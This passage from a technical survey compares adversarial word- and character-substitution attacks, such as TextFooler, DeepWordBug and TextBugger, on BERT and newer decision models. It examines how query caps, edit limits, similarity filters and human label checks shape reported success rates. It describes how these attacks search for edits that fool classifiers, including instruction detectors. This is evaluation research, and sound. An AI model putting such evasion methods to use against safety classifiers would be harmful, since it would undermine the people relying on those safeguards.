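| 885 | 88 | 886 | none | 0 |

In the two short texts, the attacker reaches the edit limit before the query limit. In the review, the edit limit allows 21 changed words, but the query limit lets the attacker try every substitute for only five. In the news article, the queries run out before the attacker has replaced any words. The filters remove many candidates before they reach the classifier, so 500 queries cover more words than the last column suggests, but ranking the words still takes the same number of queries.

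Limiting the number of edits instead of the percentage lets an attack change a smaller share of a long text than of a short one. Five changed words are a quarter of an MR sentence but only 2% of an IMDb review. Of the twelve attacks that Asthana and colleagues ran, FasterGenetic, Genetic and IGA limit the percentage of changed words, while HotFlip and Pruthi limit the number.

TextFooler has neither limit and relies on a sentence-similarity filter. The filter's effect also depends on length, since changing one word alters a smaller part of a long text. When Jin and colleagues removed the filter, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, but only from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDb. This is consistent with the filter being stricter on short texts. On SNLI, however, whose texts are shorter still, accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues note that the encoder behind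 the filter is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 words.

### TextFooler against BERT on five corpora

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each corpus. Their Fake News corpus comes from a Kaggle competition and consists of articles labelled as fake or not. The success rates and numbers of changed words in the table are calculated from its other columns and are approximate.

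| Corpus | Average words | Accuracy before and after | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% to 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 3 | 0.65 | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% to 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 9 | 0.57 | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% to 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 21 | 0.74 | 827 |
| IMDb | 215 | 90.9% to 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 13 | 0.86 | 1,134 |
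| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% to 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 104 | 0.76 | 4,403 |

The corpora rank differently on each measure. After-attack accuracy is almost the same on AG News and IMDb, and with 1,000 texts the 1.1-point gap could easily be chance. AG News looks much harder to attack by perturbation rate, since TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words there and 6.1% on IMDb, but IMDb looks harder by the number of words changed, which was 13 per text compared with 9 on AG News. Fake News needed 104 changes per article, yet its perturbation rate is about half that of AG News.

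A statement such as "news is more robust than film reviews" is therefore incomplete without the measure of robustness used. The perturbation rate is more relevant to whether a reader would notice the edits. The number of changes matters more to someone editing by hand, and the number of queries matters to someone who pays for each query or might be blocked for sending too many.

Similarity adds little to this comparison. Across Jin and colleagues' classification tests, the perturbation rate (the share of words changed) accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity. The high similarity on IMDb mostly reflects the small share of words changed, so it is not separate evidence that the edits preserved meaning better there.

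The paper's reported averages imply that TextFooler changed about 8 words per IMDb review against a convolutional network, 11 against an LSTM and 13 against BERT. The last two figures contradict the paper's claim that it changed ten words or fewer per review.

The choice of classifier can change which corpora look robust. IMDb was the easiest corpus to attack when the classifier was the convolutional network, with an after-attack accuracy of 0.0%, but the second hardest when it was BERT. Only Fake News kept the same rank, with the highest after-attack accuracy for all three classifiers.

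Length may not be the reason for that. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a classifier label a real article as fake, but the reverse was much harder. After-attack accuracy on this corpus therefore depends on how many articles of each kind the test set contains. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't have processed all of an average Fake News article. If all 104 changes fell in the part it processed, they altered at least a fifth of the words there, nearly twice the reported perturbation rate.

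TextFooler's query count rose a little more slowly than text length, with about 8 queries per word on MR and AG News and about 5 on IMDb and Fake News. A fixed limit per text is therefore much tighter on long texts, while a limit per word is slightly looser. *Searching for an Effective Defender* sets a limit of 50 queries per word, or about 1,000 for an MR sentence and 10,750 for an IMDb review, which is well above TextFooler's average on both corpora.

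### A cap of 500 queries

Asthana and colleagues capped attacks at 500 queries, about three times the average number TextFooler uses on MR but less than half the average it uses on IMDb. Under this cap, TextFooler succeeded on 94% of SST-2 texts but only 51% of IMDb reviews. In a study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues that had no cap, it succeeded on 99.4% of IMDb reviews.

The 500-query cap is a plausible cause of the gap in success rates. In the uncapped study, TextFooler's successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took 515 queries on average, so the cap would have stopped many of them. Particle swarm optimisation needed about 141,000 queries, and its success rate was 100% without the cap and 27% with it. BAE needed only 293 queries, and its rates were much closer, at 43% without the cap and 36% with it.

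The genetic algorithm does not fit this explanation. It averaged 3,558 queries in the uncapped study and succeeded on 38% of reviews. Asthana and colleagues report a 46% success rate, but they used a version from a different toolkit.

The two studies differ in other ways too:

- **Classifiers.** Asthana and colleagues combined results for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model of the same period, while the other study attacked only RoBERTa. This probably matters little, since across all attacks and corpora the three models' rates lay between 61% and 66%.
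- **Text the classifier reads.** In Asthana and colleagues' study, the IMDb classifiers received at most 128 tokens, although the reviews averaged 231 words. An attack that ranks every word wastes queries on words the classifier never sees.
- **Test texts.** The reported counts imply about 19,400 TextFooler attacks on IMDb, compared with 170 in the other study.
- **Denominator.** Asthana and colleagues attacked only correctly classified texts, while the other study divided by all perturbed texts.

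Jin and colleagues' results show how much such differences can change the success rate. In their test, TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries on IMDb, so no 500-query cap applied, yet it succeeded on only about 85% of reviews. The cap may still explain most of the drop to 51%, but showing this would require running the same attack on the same texts and classifier under several query limits. For a word-by-word attack such as TextFooler, one run is enough if researchers record how many queries each success took, because they can then calculate the success rate under any lower limit.

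### The order of attacks across six corpora

The same experiment is the broadest comparison of attacks across corpora. Asthana and colleagues used two toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, to run twelve attacks on three sentiment corpora and three corpora of abusive comments. One of the sentiment corpora, Climate Change, consists of tweets labelled negative, neutral or positive. In the abuse corpora, they attacked only the toxic texts.

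The table gives success rates in percent. Each corpus's average text length in words is in brackets, and an asterisk marks attacks from OpenAttack. DeepWordBug and Pruthi misspell words. TextBugger, which both toolkits offer, also misspells words, and the OpenAttack version substitutes words too.

| Attack | Hatebase (14) | Climate Change (17) | SST-2 (19) | Civil Comments (51) | Wikipedia Talk (68) | IMDb (231) |
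|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER* | 67 | 62 | 63 | 75 | 66 | 88 |
| TextBugger* | 54 | 81 | 65 | 97 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepWordBug | 76 | 86 | 79 | 99 | 79 | 74 |
| TextBugger | 56 | 74 | 68 | 95 | 65 | 57 |
| TextFooler | 83 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 82 | 51 |
| Genetic* | 13 | 67 | 34 | 80 | 45 | 46 |
| BAE | 61 | 52 | 68 | 71 | 61 | 36 |
| HotFlip* | 35 | 52 | 42 | 75 | 37 | 36 |
| Particle swarm | 35 | 59 | 72 | 62 | 31 | 27 |
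| Pruthi | 40 | 43 | 59 | 67 | 35 | 19 |
| FasterGenetic | 33 | 38 | 30 | 66 | 32 | 11 |
| IGA | 54 | 52 | 59 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

DeepWordBug is among the top three attacks on all six corpora, and FasterGenetic is always among the bottom three. TextFooler comes first or second on five corpora but fifth on IMDb, so judging it by IMDb alone would underestimate its rank on the others.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between IMDb and SST-2, both film-review corpora, it is only 0.43. With twelve attacks, it would have to be about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the order on one corpus is weak evidence of the order on the other. The table compares both with the remaining corpora.

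| Corpus | Average words | Agreement with IMDb | Agreement with SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Climate Change | 17 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.43 | – |
| Civil Comments | 51 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia Talk | 68 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| IMDb | 231 | – | 0.43 |

The ranking on IMDb is most similar to the one on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the ranking on SST-2 is most similar to the one on abusive tweets. In both cases the closest match differs in subject and labels but is nearer in length. Length doesn't explain everything, since the ranking on the short Climate Change tweets matches IMDb's almost as well as the ranking on the longer Civil Comments does.

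A technical failure, or a decision not to run the attack, looks more likely to explain IGA's success rates of zero than complete robustness. IGA uses a genetic algorithm, which can take many queries to find a successful change, so the query cap might have stopped it on long texts. But it succeeded on 64% of Civil Comments texts, which average 51 words, and on none from Wikipedia Talk, which average 68. Many Wikipedia comments must be shorter than 51 words, and IGA should have fooled the classifier on some of them. Leaving IGA out lowers the correlation between IMDb and SST-2 slightly, to 0.38, so it did not cause the disagreement between them.

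The choice of toolkit may explain why some attacks did better on IMDb than on SST-2 and others did worse. All eight *TextAttack* attacks did worse on IMDb, while three of the four OpenAttack attacks did better. TextBugger's success rate fell from 68% on SST-2 to 57% on IMDb in *TextAttack*, but rose from 65% to 79% in OpenAttack. The two versions differ, though, because only OpenAttack's has access to the classifier's internals. The OpenAttack attacks also changed more words per text than any of the others. An attack that changes many words needs less searching to find the few that matter, so a query cap should restrict it less. VIPER's lead on IMDb could come from being allowed to change more words, from the way OpenAttack applies the cap, or from both.

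The attacks were not run on the same texts. On SST-2, the counts imply that TextFooler attempted about 5,900 attacks and VIPER about 94,000. On IMDb, the success rates of the twelve attacks add up to 524%, so if every attack had been tried on every review, about five would have succeeded on the average review. But Asthana and colleagues report that more than three rarely succeeded on the same review.

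One reversal holds up against most of these objections. TextFooler and the *TextAttack* version of TextBugger come from the same toolkit, and each was run about 5,900 times on SST-2. TextFooler led by 26 points on SST-2 but trailed by 6 on IMDb.

The kind of edit limit has no clear effect in these results. If limits on the number of edits made long texts harder to attack, the attacks that use them should show the largest drops in success rate from SST-2 to IMDb's longer texts. Pruthi's rate was 40 points lower on IMDb, but HotFlip's was only 6 points lower. Among the attacks with a percentage limit, FasterGenetic's rate was 19 points lower and Genetic's was 12 points higher. All of these attacks also had a query cap, so the table can't separate its effect from that of the edit limits.

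### Evidence that length matters little

By contrast, *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) found that text length had little effect on the success rate of attacks on sentiment classifiers from Google, IBM and Microsoft, using texts of up to 200 words. Attacks on longer texts were slightly weaker on the Google and IBM services, where they changed the classifier's confidence less. The time needed per text generally rose with length on the Google and Microsoft services, while on IBM's it rose up to about 60 words and then fluctuated.

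A finding about text length from one attack may not hold for another that searches differently. When TextBugger has no access to the classifier's internals, it first submits each sentence separately and ranks the sentences by the classifier's confidence. It then deletes words one at a time to see which matter most, starting with the most important sentence. For each word it tries five kinds of edit, such as swapping two letters or inserting a space. In a text of ten sentences with 20 words each, TextBugger can make its first edit after about 30 queries, while TextFooler needs about 200 just to rank the words.

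Li and colleagues also compared IMDb with MR on ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services. TextBugger's average success rate was 89% on IMDb and 90% on MR, but the two rates differed widely on some classifiers. The rate was 66% on IMDb and 95% on MR for Mashape, and 85% on IMDb and 66% on MR for Facebook's fastText. A test on only one classifier could have suggested that long reviews were much harder or much easier to attack.

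The baseline, a version of DeepWordBug set to change 10% of the words, averaged 51% on IMDb and 63% on MR. This allowed about 22 changes in an IMDb review and three in an MR text, which averaged 32 words in the version of the corpus used. The attack was not more effective on the long texts, despite the larger number of edits.

The pattern reversed when TextBugger had access to the classifier's gradients, which show how strongly each word affects the output. It could then rank the words in a long text without extra queries. Its success rate was higher on IMDb than on MR for all three classifiers tested this way, for example 87% compared with 80% for an LSTM. It also changed a smaller share of the words, 6.9% compared with 10.2%. This fits the idea that long texts are hard to attack mainly because searching them takes many queries. However, the two corpora differ in more than length, so the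 comparison does not isolate the effect of query count.

These results conflict less with the later ones than they seem to. The 2018 test of length stopped at 200 words, shorter than the average IMDb review. Asthana and colleagues found that DeepWordBug succeeded on most texts under 500 words, but that DeepWordBug, TextBugger, BAE, TextFooler and especially IGA failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. They combined all six corpora, and texts that long can hardly come from the tweet or single-sentence corpora, so the finding may partly reflect which corpora contain long texts rather than length itself. The 2018 result is of little use for texts as long as a legal judgment or a full academic article.

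### When a small budget looks like robustness

Query limits can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on a dense retriever, a model that ranks passages by relevance to a search query. In their test, the attacker makes simple edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping letters or deleting words, until the model ranks it first.

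Tamber and colleagues attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist adversarial edits, using both a small and a large search. The small search kept 8 versions of the passage at each step, tried 8 changes to each, and stopped after 128 steps, for at most about 8,000 candidates. The large search used limits of 16, 16 and 512, for at most about 131,000. The second retriever's advantage looked much greater under the small search, and Tamber and colleagues warn that small budgets can give "a false sense of robustness".

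The main results, all from the large search, suggest why. With medium-strength training, simple edits still succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary model. But the attack needed 161 steps on average instead of 63, with each failure counted as 512 steps. A limit of 128 steps would therefore stop many attacks on the trained model but few on the ordinary one, and the small search would make a slower attack look like one that no longer worked.

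The figures don't apply directly to IMDb or AG News, because the attacks targeted a dense retriever rather than a text classifier and these edits did not have to preserve the passage's meaning. But if attacks on long texts need more queries, a fixed cap will make a corpus of long texts look robust in the same way. Tamber and colleagues report how much effort each successful attack took, which helps to show whether a failed attack was impossible or stopped too early.

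### Decision models in 2026

The classifiers attacked in the IMDb studies in earlier sections all date from 2019 or before. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer decision models, which receive instructions and possible answers together with the text and return a choice, a probability or a score. One model can therefore handle many tasks without further training. The researchers designed their attacks against one such model, Jev, and ran eight text attacks on four datasets: SST-2, the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, the spam messages of SMS Spam, and PromptShield, where the task is to spot instructions planted in a text.

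The success rates below are percentages of the items that Jev answered correctly before the attack. Charmer is an attack that changes individual characters.

| Attack | Average queries | SST-2 | MMLU | PromptShield | SMS Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 5,756 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 83.5 |
| SememePSO | 2,027 | 64.3 | 92.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| TextFooler | 329 | 30.6 | 83.8 | 34.8 | 11.3 |
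| DeepWordBug | 115 | 22.4 | 52.9 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Best of the other four | 11 to 16 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 6.2 |

The attacks rank more consistently here than in the 2022 comparison, with Charmer first and SememePSO second on every dataset. But those two also used by far the most queries, and Lan and colleagues did not set a common query limit. Under a cap of 500 queries, both would have stopped most of their searches early, and TextFooler might have come first. The results also show why a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence of robustness, since TextFooler fooled Jev on fewer than a third of the SST-2 texts while Charmer fooled it on nearly all of them.

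Lan and colleagues also ran TextFooler on other tasks. To check whether an altered text still had its original answer, they used two other language models rather than human readers, and both models had to answer correctly. The table shows nine of the sixteen groups of data.

| Dataset | Task | TextFooler's success rate | Success rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | Choose the relevant passage | 95.9% | 4.1% |
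| MMLU | Answer knowledge questions | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| ESCI | Judge a product's relevance to a search | 52.4% | 2.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Identify unsafe content | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| PromptShield | Detect planted instructions | 34.8% | 15.7% |
| SST-2 | Classify sentiment | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| SMS Spam | Identify spam | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| BFCL | Choose a software function | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| FSD | Make simulated driving decisions | 3.2% | 0.0% |

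The same attack on the same model succeeded on 3% to 96% of items, depending on the dataset. Once the check removes altered texts whose answer may have changed, the range shrinks to 0% to 16% and the order changes. NevIR drops from first to sixth, while PromptShield and SST-2 move to the top. Each row covers only 42 to 204 items, so small differences mean little. The datasets also differ in their tasks, the number of possible answers and the parts of the input the attacker may edit, so none of these gaps can be attributed to length alone.

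Very low error rates under attack may not reflect the attack, because a decision model can give different answers to the same request. When Lan and colleagues sent each unchanged driving request eight times, Jev made at least one error on 3.2% of them, the same share as under TextFooler. On a set of security incidents, repetition alone produced errors on 10% of the items, compared with 20% under TextFooler.

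The dataset also affects which model looks most robust. Lan and colleagues tested five other decision models on the texts altered for Jev, without adapting the texts further. In a format where the model judges whether each possible answer is true, OpenJEV had the highest checked attack success rate of the five on PromptShield (36.0%) and the lowest on MMLU (13.5%), so it looked the least robust on PromptShield and the most robust on MMLU.

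## Whether the altered text keeps its label

An attack success rate counts every changed prediction, including any that are correct because the edit changed the true label. When Lan and colleagues checked for this, they ruled out nearly all of TextFooler's successes on NevIR. How often an edit changes the correct label depends on what the labels mean, so the same attack can preserve most labels on one corpus and change most of them on another.

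### One edit, several kinds of label

A sentiment label can depend on the strength of a single phrase. One MR reviewer wrote that a film's direction, script and lead performance make for "a mildly entertaining 77 minutes". In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "mildly entertaining" to "marginally comical", and BERT's prediction went from positive, with 99.5% confidence, to negative. The new words slightly weaken what was already faint praise, though neither is the opposite of the word it replaced. Many people would read the result as a complaint, so BERT's new prediction is at least defensible.

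Topic labels stay correct after much worse edits. An AG News item headed "Around the world" reports that a scientist analysed the blood of the poisoned Ukrainian presidential candidate Viktor Yushchenko. The PWWS attack changed "world" to "cosmos" and "blood" to "lineage". The result is absurd, but a reader would still label it World, so it is a valid adversarial example if the only requirement is that the label stays the same.

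Changing one name or number can reverse a factual claim. In another AG News item, TextFooler changed the value of the Ansari X Prize, a contest for private space flight, from $10 million to 10 billion. The item is still about space flight, so its topic label holds. But if the sentence were in a fact-checking corpus, paired with evidence that the prize is $10 million, the evidence would support the original and refute the altered version, so a classifier's answer should change. In a story about arthritis drugs, TextFooler also changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia", which would likewise reverse a claim about where the patients live.

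Abusive comments tend to keep their label when altered because they often contain several insults. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon" in a Wikipedia comment, and XLNet then rated the comment non-toxic, even though the writer later calls people fools with no brains. TextFooler replaced the same word with "cretin", which is just as rude.

Some researchers make small edits to a text that change its correct label, to test whether a classifier changes its answer. The originals and their edited versions form a contrast set. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested classifiers on a contrast set made from IMDb reviews. The best score was 99.6% on the original reviews and 95.7% on the edited ones. A good sentiment classifier therefore usually changes its answer when a review's sentiment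 changes. An attack evaluation without human readers to check the labels would count each of those correct answers as a successful attack.

### Readers' ratings on six corpora

Asthana and colleagues randomly sampled 30 altered texts from their successful attacks for each combination of attack, classifier and corpus, or 15 for IMDb because its reviews are long. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each text from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity. The researchers counted the label as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3. They counted a median of exactly 3 as a lost label, except for tweets whose correct label was neutral.

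In the three sentiment corpora, about half of the altered texts kept their label (48.3% of the Climate Change tweets, 50.7% of the SST-2 texts and 52.4% of the IMDb reviews). In the three corpora of abusive comments, between 80.7% and 81.3% did. The average over all 5,581 texts was 67.6%, but none of the six corpora was close to that figure. Length made little difference, since IMDb reviews kept their label only slightly more often than SST-2 texts, which were a twelfth as long.

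Repeated insults may explain part of the gap between sentiment and abuse, and the study design may explain some of it too. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, so an altered comment passed if the raters still found it toxic, and nobody checked whether harmless comments stayed harmless.

The sentiment figures probably overstate how often the attacks changed the meaning. VIPER replaces characters with look-alikes, so every word is still there for a reader who can make them out. Yet only 35% of its IMDb reviews kept their label, the lowest share of any attack on that corpus. Five people answering at random would put the median on the correct side of 3 about 32% of the time. DeepWordBug kept the label on 80% of IMDb reviews but only 58% of SST-2 texts, although a misspelling such as "aateurish" does not turn a bad review into a good one. Raters may have chosen 3, the neutral score,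 because a text was hard to read or because the original already seemed neutral to them. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, so it is unclear how many labels the raters would have missed without an attack.

Even so, the ratings change which attacks look strongest. The table shows the share of labels kept and the valid success rate (estimated as before) for five attacks, both in percent. TextBugger is the *TextAttack* version.

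| Attack | SST-2: label kept | SST-2: valid success | IMDb: label kept | IMDb: valid success | Wikipedia Talk: label kept | Wikipedia Talk: valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 46 | 80 | 59 | 84 | 66 |
| TextBugger | 67 | 46 | 56 | 32 | 89 | 58 |
| TextFooler | 43 | 40 | 41 | 21 | 74 | 61 |
| VIPER | 54 | 34 | 35 | 31 | 87 | 57 |
| BAE | 31 | 21 | 45 | 16 | 79 | 48 |

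DeepWordBug now ranks first on all three corpora, ahead of the earlier leaders, TextFooler and VIPER, though by less than a point on SST-2. TextFooler and VIPER still swap order between corpora, but the gaps between them shrink to 6 and 10 points. Both gaps could be due to chance, because each estimate of how many altered texts keep their label comes from about 90 texts (45 on IMDb) and has a margin of error of up to 10 points (15 on IMDb).

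### Why two checks on IMDb disagree

The 52% for IMDb is far below the rates in the study of human attackers, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. There, TextFooler preserved the sentiment in 93% of its successful attacks, and every algorithm preserved it in at least 82%. The studies differ in their mix of attacks, rating rule and raters, any of which could contribute to the gap.

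The mix of attacks explains little of the difference between the two studies. Asthana and colleagues' 52% pools eleven attacks, including several that misspell words, while the other study ran only four. But Asthana and colleagues also ran those four, in versions from the same toolkit, and all four kept the label less often in their check than in the other study. The gap ranged from 29 percentage points for the genetic algorithm to 52 for TextFooler, which kept the label on only 41% of reviews in Asthana and colleagues' check.

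The two studies' rating rules can give different results for the same ratings. The study of human attackers used the average of three or four ratings and left out ties, while Asthana and colleagues used the median. Suppose five people rate an altered positive review 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The review keeps its label under the first rule because the average is 3.4, but loses it under the second because the median is 3. If all five people choose 3, the review is left out under the first rule and counted as a lost label under the second.

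Leaving out the ties can't explain much of the gap by itself, because the researchers excluded only 80 of roughly 1,200 rated texts. If TextFooler's reviews had a proportional share of those ties, counting them as lost labels would lower the share that kept their label from 93% to about 87%. Using the average instead of the median could matter more, but measuring that would require applying both rules to the same ratings.

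The difference between the two groups of raters may matter most. The study of human attackers recruited its raters on Prolific, another marketplace for paid research tasks, and also had them rate the unaltered reviews. Their average ratings agreed closely with IMDb's labels (r = 0.89), so they could recognise the sentiment of an ordinary review. There is no such check on the Mechanical Turk raters. Without one, the 41% and the 93% can't be treated as measurements of the same thing, and a gap that large between two corpora in two studies would be weak evidence that the corpora differ. The comparison between sentiment and abuse is safer because Asthana and colleagues used the same procedure for both.

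### Meaning and grammar under stricter limits

Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT on IMDb, Yelp and MR, and a genetic algorithm against an LSTM on IMDb. For each attack and corpus, they took 100 successful examples and showed ten crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70.

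The wording of the question put to human judges affects their answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Their own question avoids this problem, but the workers who answered it still often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's, or 38% overall. One common error was "a" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. TextFooler's rate also varied by corpus, from 28.3% on MR to 52.8% on IMDb and 61.2% on Yelp. Longer reviews give an attack more chances to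 introduce an error, so these differences partly reflect review length.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any change in which LanguageTool found a new error. The table shows the effect, including on SNLI and on MNLI, another corpus of sentence pairs. Each of the last two columns gives the strict version's success rate with one limit removed.

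| Corpus | Meaning rating, before and after | Success before | Success after | Without the sentence limit | Without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

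Attack success fell by 71 to 88 points, and the ranking of the corpora changed. Of the three review corpora, Yelp was the easiest to attack under the old limits and the hardest under the new ones, while IMDb went from hardest to easiest. A claim that one corpus is more robust than another can therefore depend on how strict the limits are.

The strict success rates do not measure how often label-preserving attacks succeed, because a limit designed to protect meaning also rejects edits that distort the text without changing its label. On AG News, such a limit might exclude the "cosmos" item, even though a classifier that misfiled it would have made a real mistake. Limits suited to reviews could therefore make a topic classifier look more robust than it is.

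Morris and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the altered texts. They used only MR sentences, because judging long texts takes so much time. People shown a mix of real and altered sentences were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They marked 57% of the altered sentences as altered by a computer, but also 19% of the real ones. Under the strict limits, their accuracy fell to 58.8%. We can't tell from the MR result whether changes would be easier or harder to detect in a long review or a news item.

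Gupta and colleagues examined TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger, PWWS and DeepWordBug, and concluded that researchers have exaggerated the success of such attacks and that a defender can easily thwart the usual evaluations. They also concluded that the field needs a more reliable metric, and they define one. Their work supports the view that a published success rate depends on the test procedure as well as the classifier.

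### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

Researchers justify the edits in word substitution attacks by claiming that the replacements are synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines that claim, mainly on attacks against a BERT classifier for AG News.

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the attack draws on synonyms from any sense. In a film review, "recommend" means to speak well of something, and WordNet lists "commend" for that sense. PWWS may instead substitute "urge", which belongs to another sense, as in "recommend that people stay at home". Chiang and Lee found that, of 26,600 words PWWS replaced, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% a synonym in the wrong one. A breakdown in their appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack,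 so the exact figures are uncertain, but right-sense synonyms are a small minority in both.

TextFooler uses even fewer listed synonyms because it draws on word vectors instead of WordNet. On AG News, only 0.8% of its substitutes were synonyms for the original word in the sense used, and 3.3% were synonyms for it in a different sense. Another 5.0% were other forms of the same word, and 90.9% were none of these. Some of that 90.9% may be acceptable, since WordNet omits many acceptable replacements, but Chiang and Lee had no readers judge this group. A program also assigned the sense of each original word, and any mistakes it made would affect the counts.

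Replacing a word with a poor synonym does not always change a text's label. Replacing "world" with "cosmos" uses the wrong sense of the word but leaves the topic intact, while replacing "mildly" with "marginally", which is close in meaning, may help to turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. The share of true synonyms is therefore a better guide to whether an altered text makes sense than to whether the classifier's new answer is wrong.

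The filters meant to remove bad substitutes often fail. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in AG News items with synonyms that matched the word's sense in context, synonyms of a different sense, antonyms or random words. They then used the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the altered text was to the original. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. Even with random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower.

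Similarity between single words is better at excluding opposites. It scored 0.98 at separating right-sense synonyms from opposites, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.63 at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 at separating right-sense synonyms from other forms of the same word, because these forms are usually closer to the original than a true synonym is. Raising the word threshold, as Morris and colleagues did, therefore favours changes such as "vote" to "voted".

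LanguageTool misses many incorrect verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. The strict attack's grammatical error rate of zero therefore means only that LanguageTool found no errors, and the 38% for the original attacks may also be too low.

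### What a similarity threshold means on another corpus

The effect of a similarity threshold of 0.85 depends on how much text the filter compares. According to Chiang and Lee, the usual versions of TextFooler and BAE compare only the 15 words around each change, whereas BERT-Attack compares the whole text. Whole AG News items scored higher than 15-word windows with the same edits. Longer texts should therefore loosen a whole-text filter more than a 15-word one.

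The similarity thresholds also measure different things. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 applies to the similarity between the candidate and the original text, while BAE's 0.936 applies to the similarity between the candidate and the text before the latest change. BERT-Attack's threshold varies by corpus and never exceeds 0.7. Morris and colleagues' 0.98 applies to scores from a different sentence encoder.

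Using the same encoder and threshold on every corpus does not make the limit equally strict. Under Morris and colleagues' strict limits, the average meaning rating was 4.18 on MR, 4.06 on IMDb and 3.94 on Yelp, where it fell just short of their own standard. These small gaps are uncertain, with 100 texts per corpus. The difference in success rates is clearer. Removing the sentence-similarity limit raised the success rate by 31 percentage points on IMDb but only 18 on Yelp and MR, so the same 0.98 threshold was blocking many more attacks on IMDb than on the other two.

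A similarity score can't show whether an altered text keeps its label, because that also depends on the task. Changing "million" to "billion" in a text of about 40 words produces the same score whether the task is to name the topic or to check the claim. The topic stays the same, but the change can make a true claim false. Before using a similarity threshold on a new corpus, researchers need readers to check how many altered texts at that score keep their original label.

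### The cost of asking readers

Paying people to check altered texts is fairly cheap when the texts are short and everyday. Asthana and colleagues paid $0.10 per rating, or $0.20 for an IMDb review. They spent about $3,200 on roughly 29,700 ratings, a little over $500 per corpus for twelve attacks on three classifiers. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per meaning rating and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts, so checking one attack on one corpus cost $60.

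To measure a label preservation rate near 50% to within five points, researchers need about 385 altered texts. At Asthana and colleagues' prices, five ratings of each text would cost about $190 for one attack on a corpus of short texts and about $385 for one on IMDb. If pay rises in proportion to length, the same check on Fake News articles, which average 885 words, would cost nearly $1,500.

Specialist corpora would probably cost even more to check. A crowdworker can tell whether a film review is favourable, but may not know whether a changed term alters the outcome of a legal case or the field of an academic article. For a fact-checking corpus, raters also have to read the evidence. Rating the unaltered texts too roughly doubles the cost, but it is the only way to separate labels that an attack changed from labels that raters would have got wrong anyway.

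## Attacks on news, encyclopaedic and academic text

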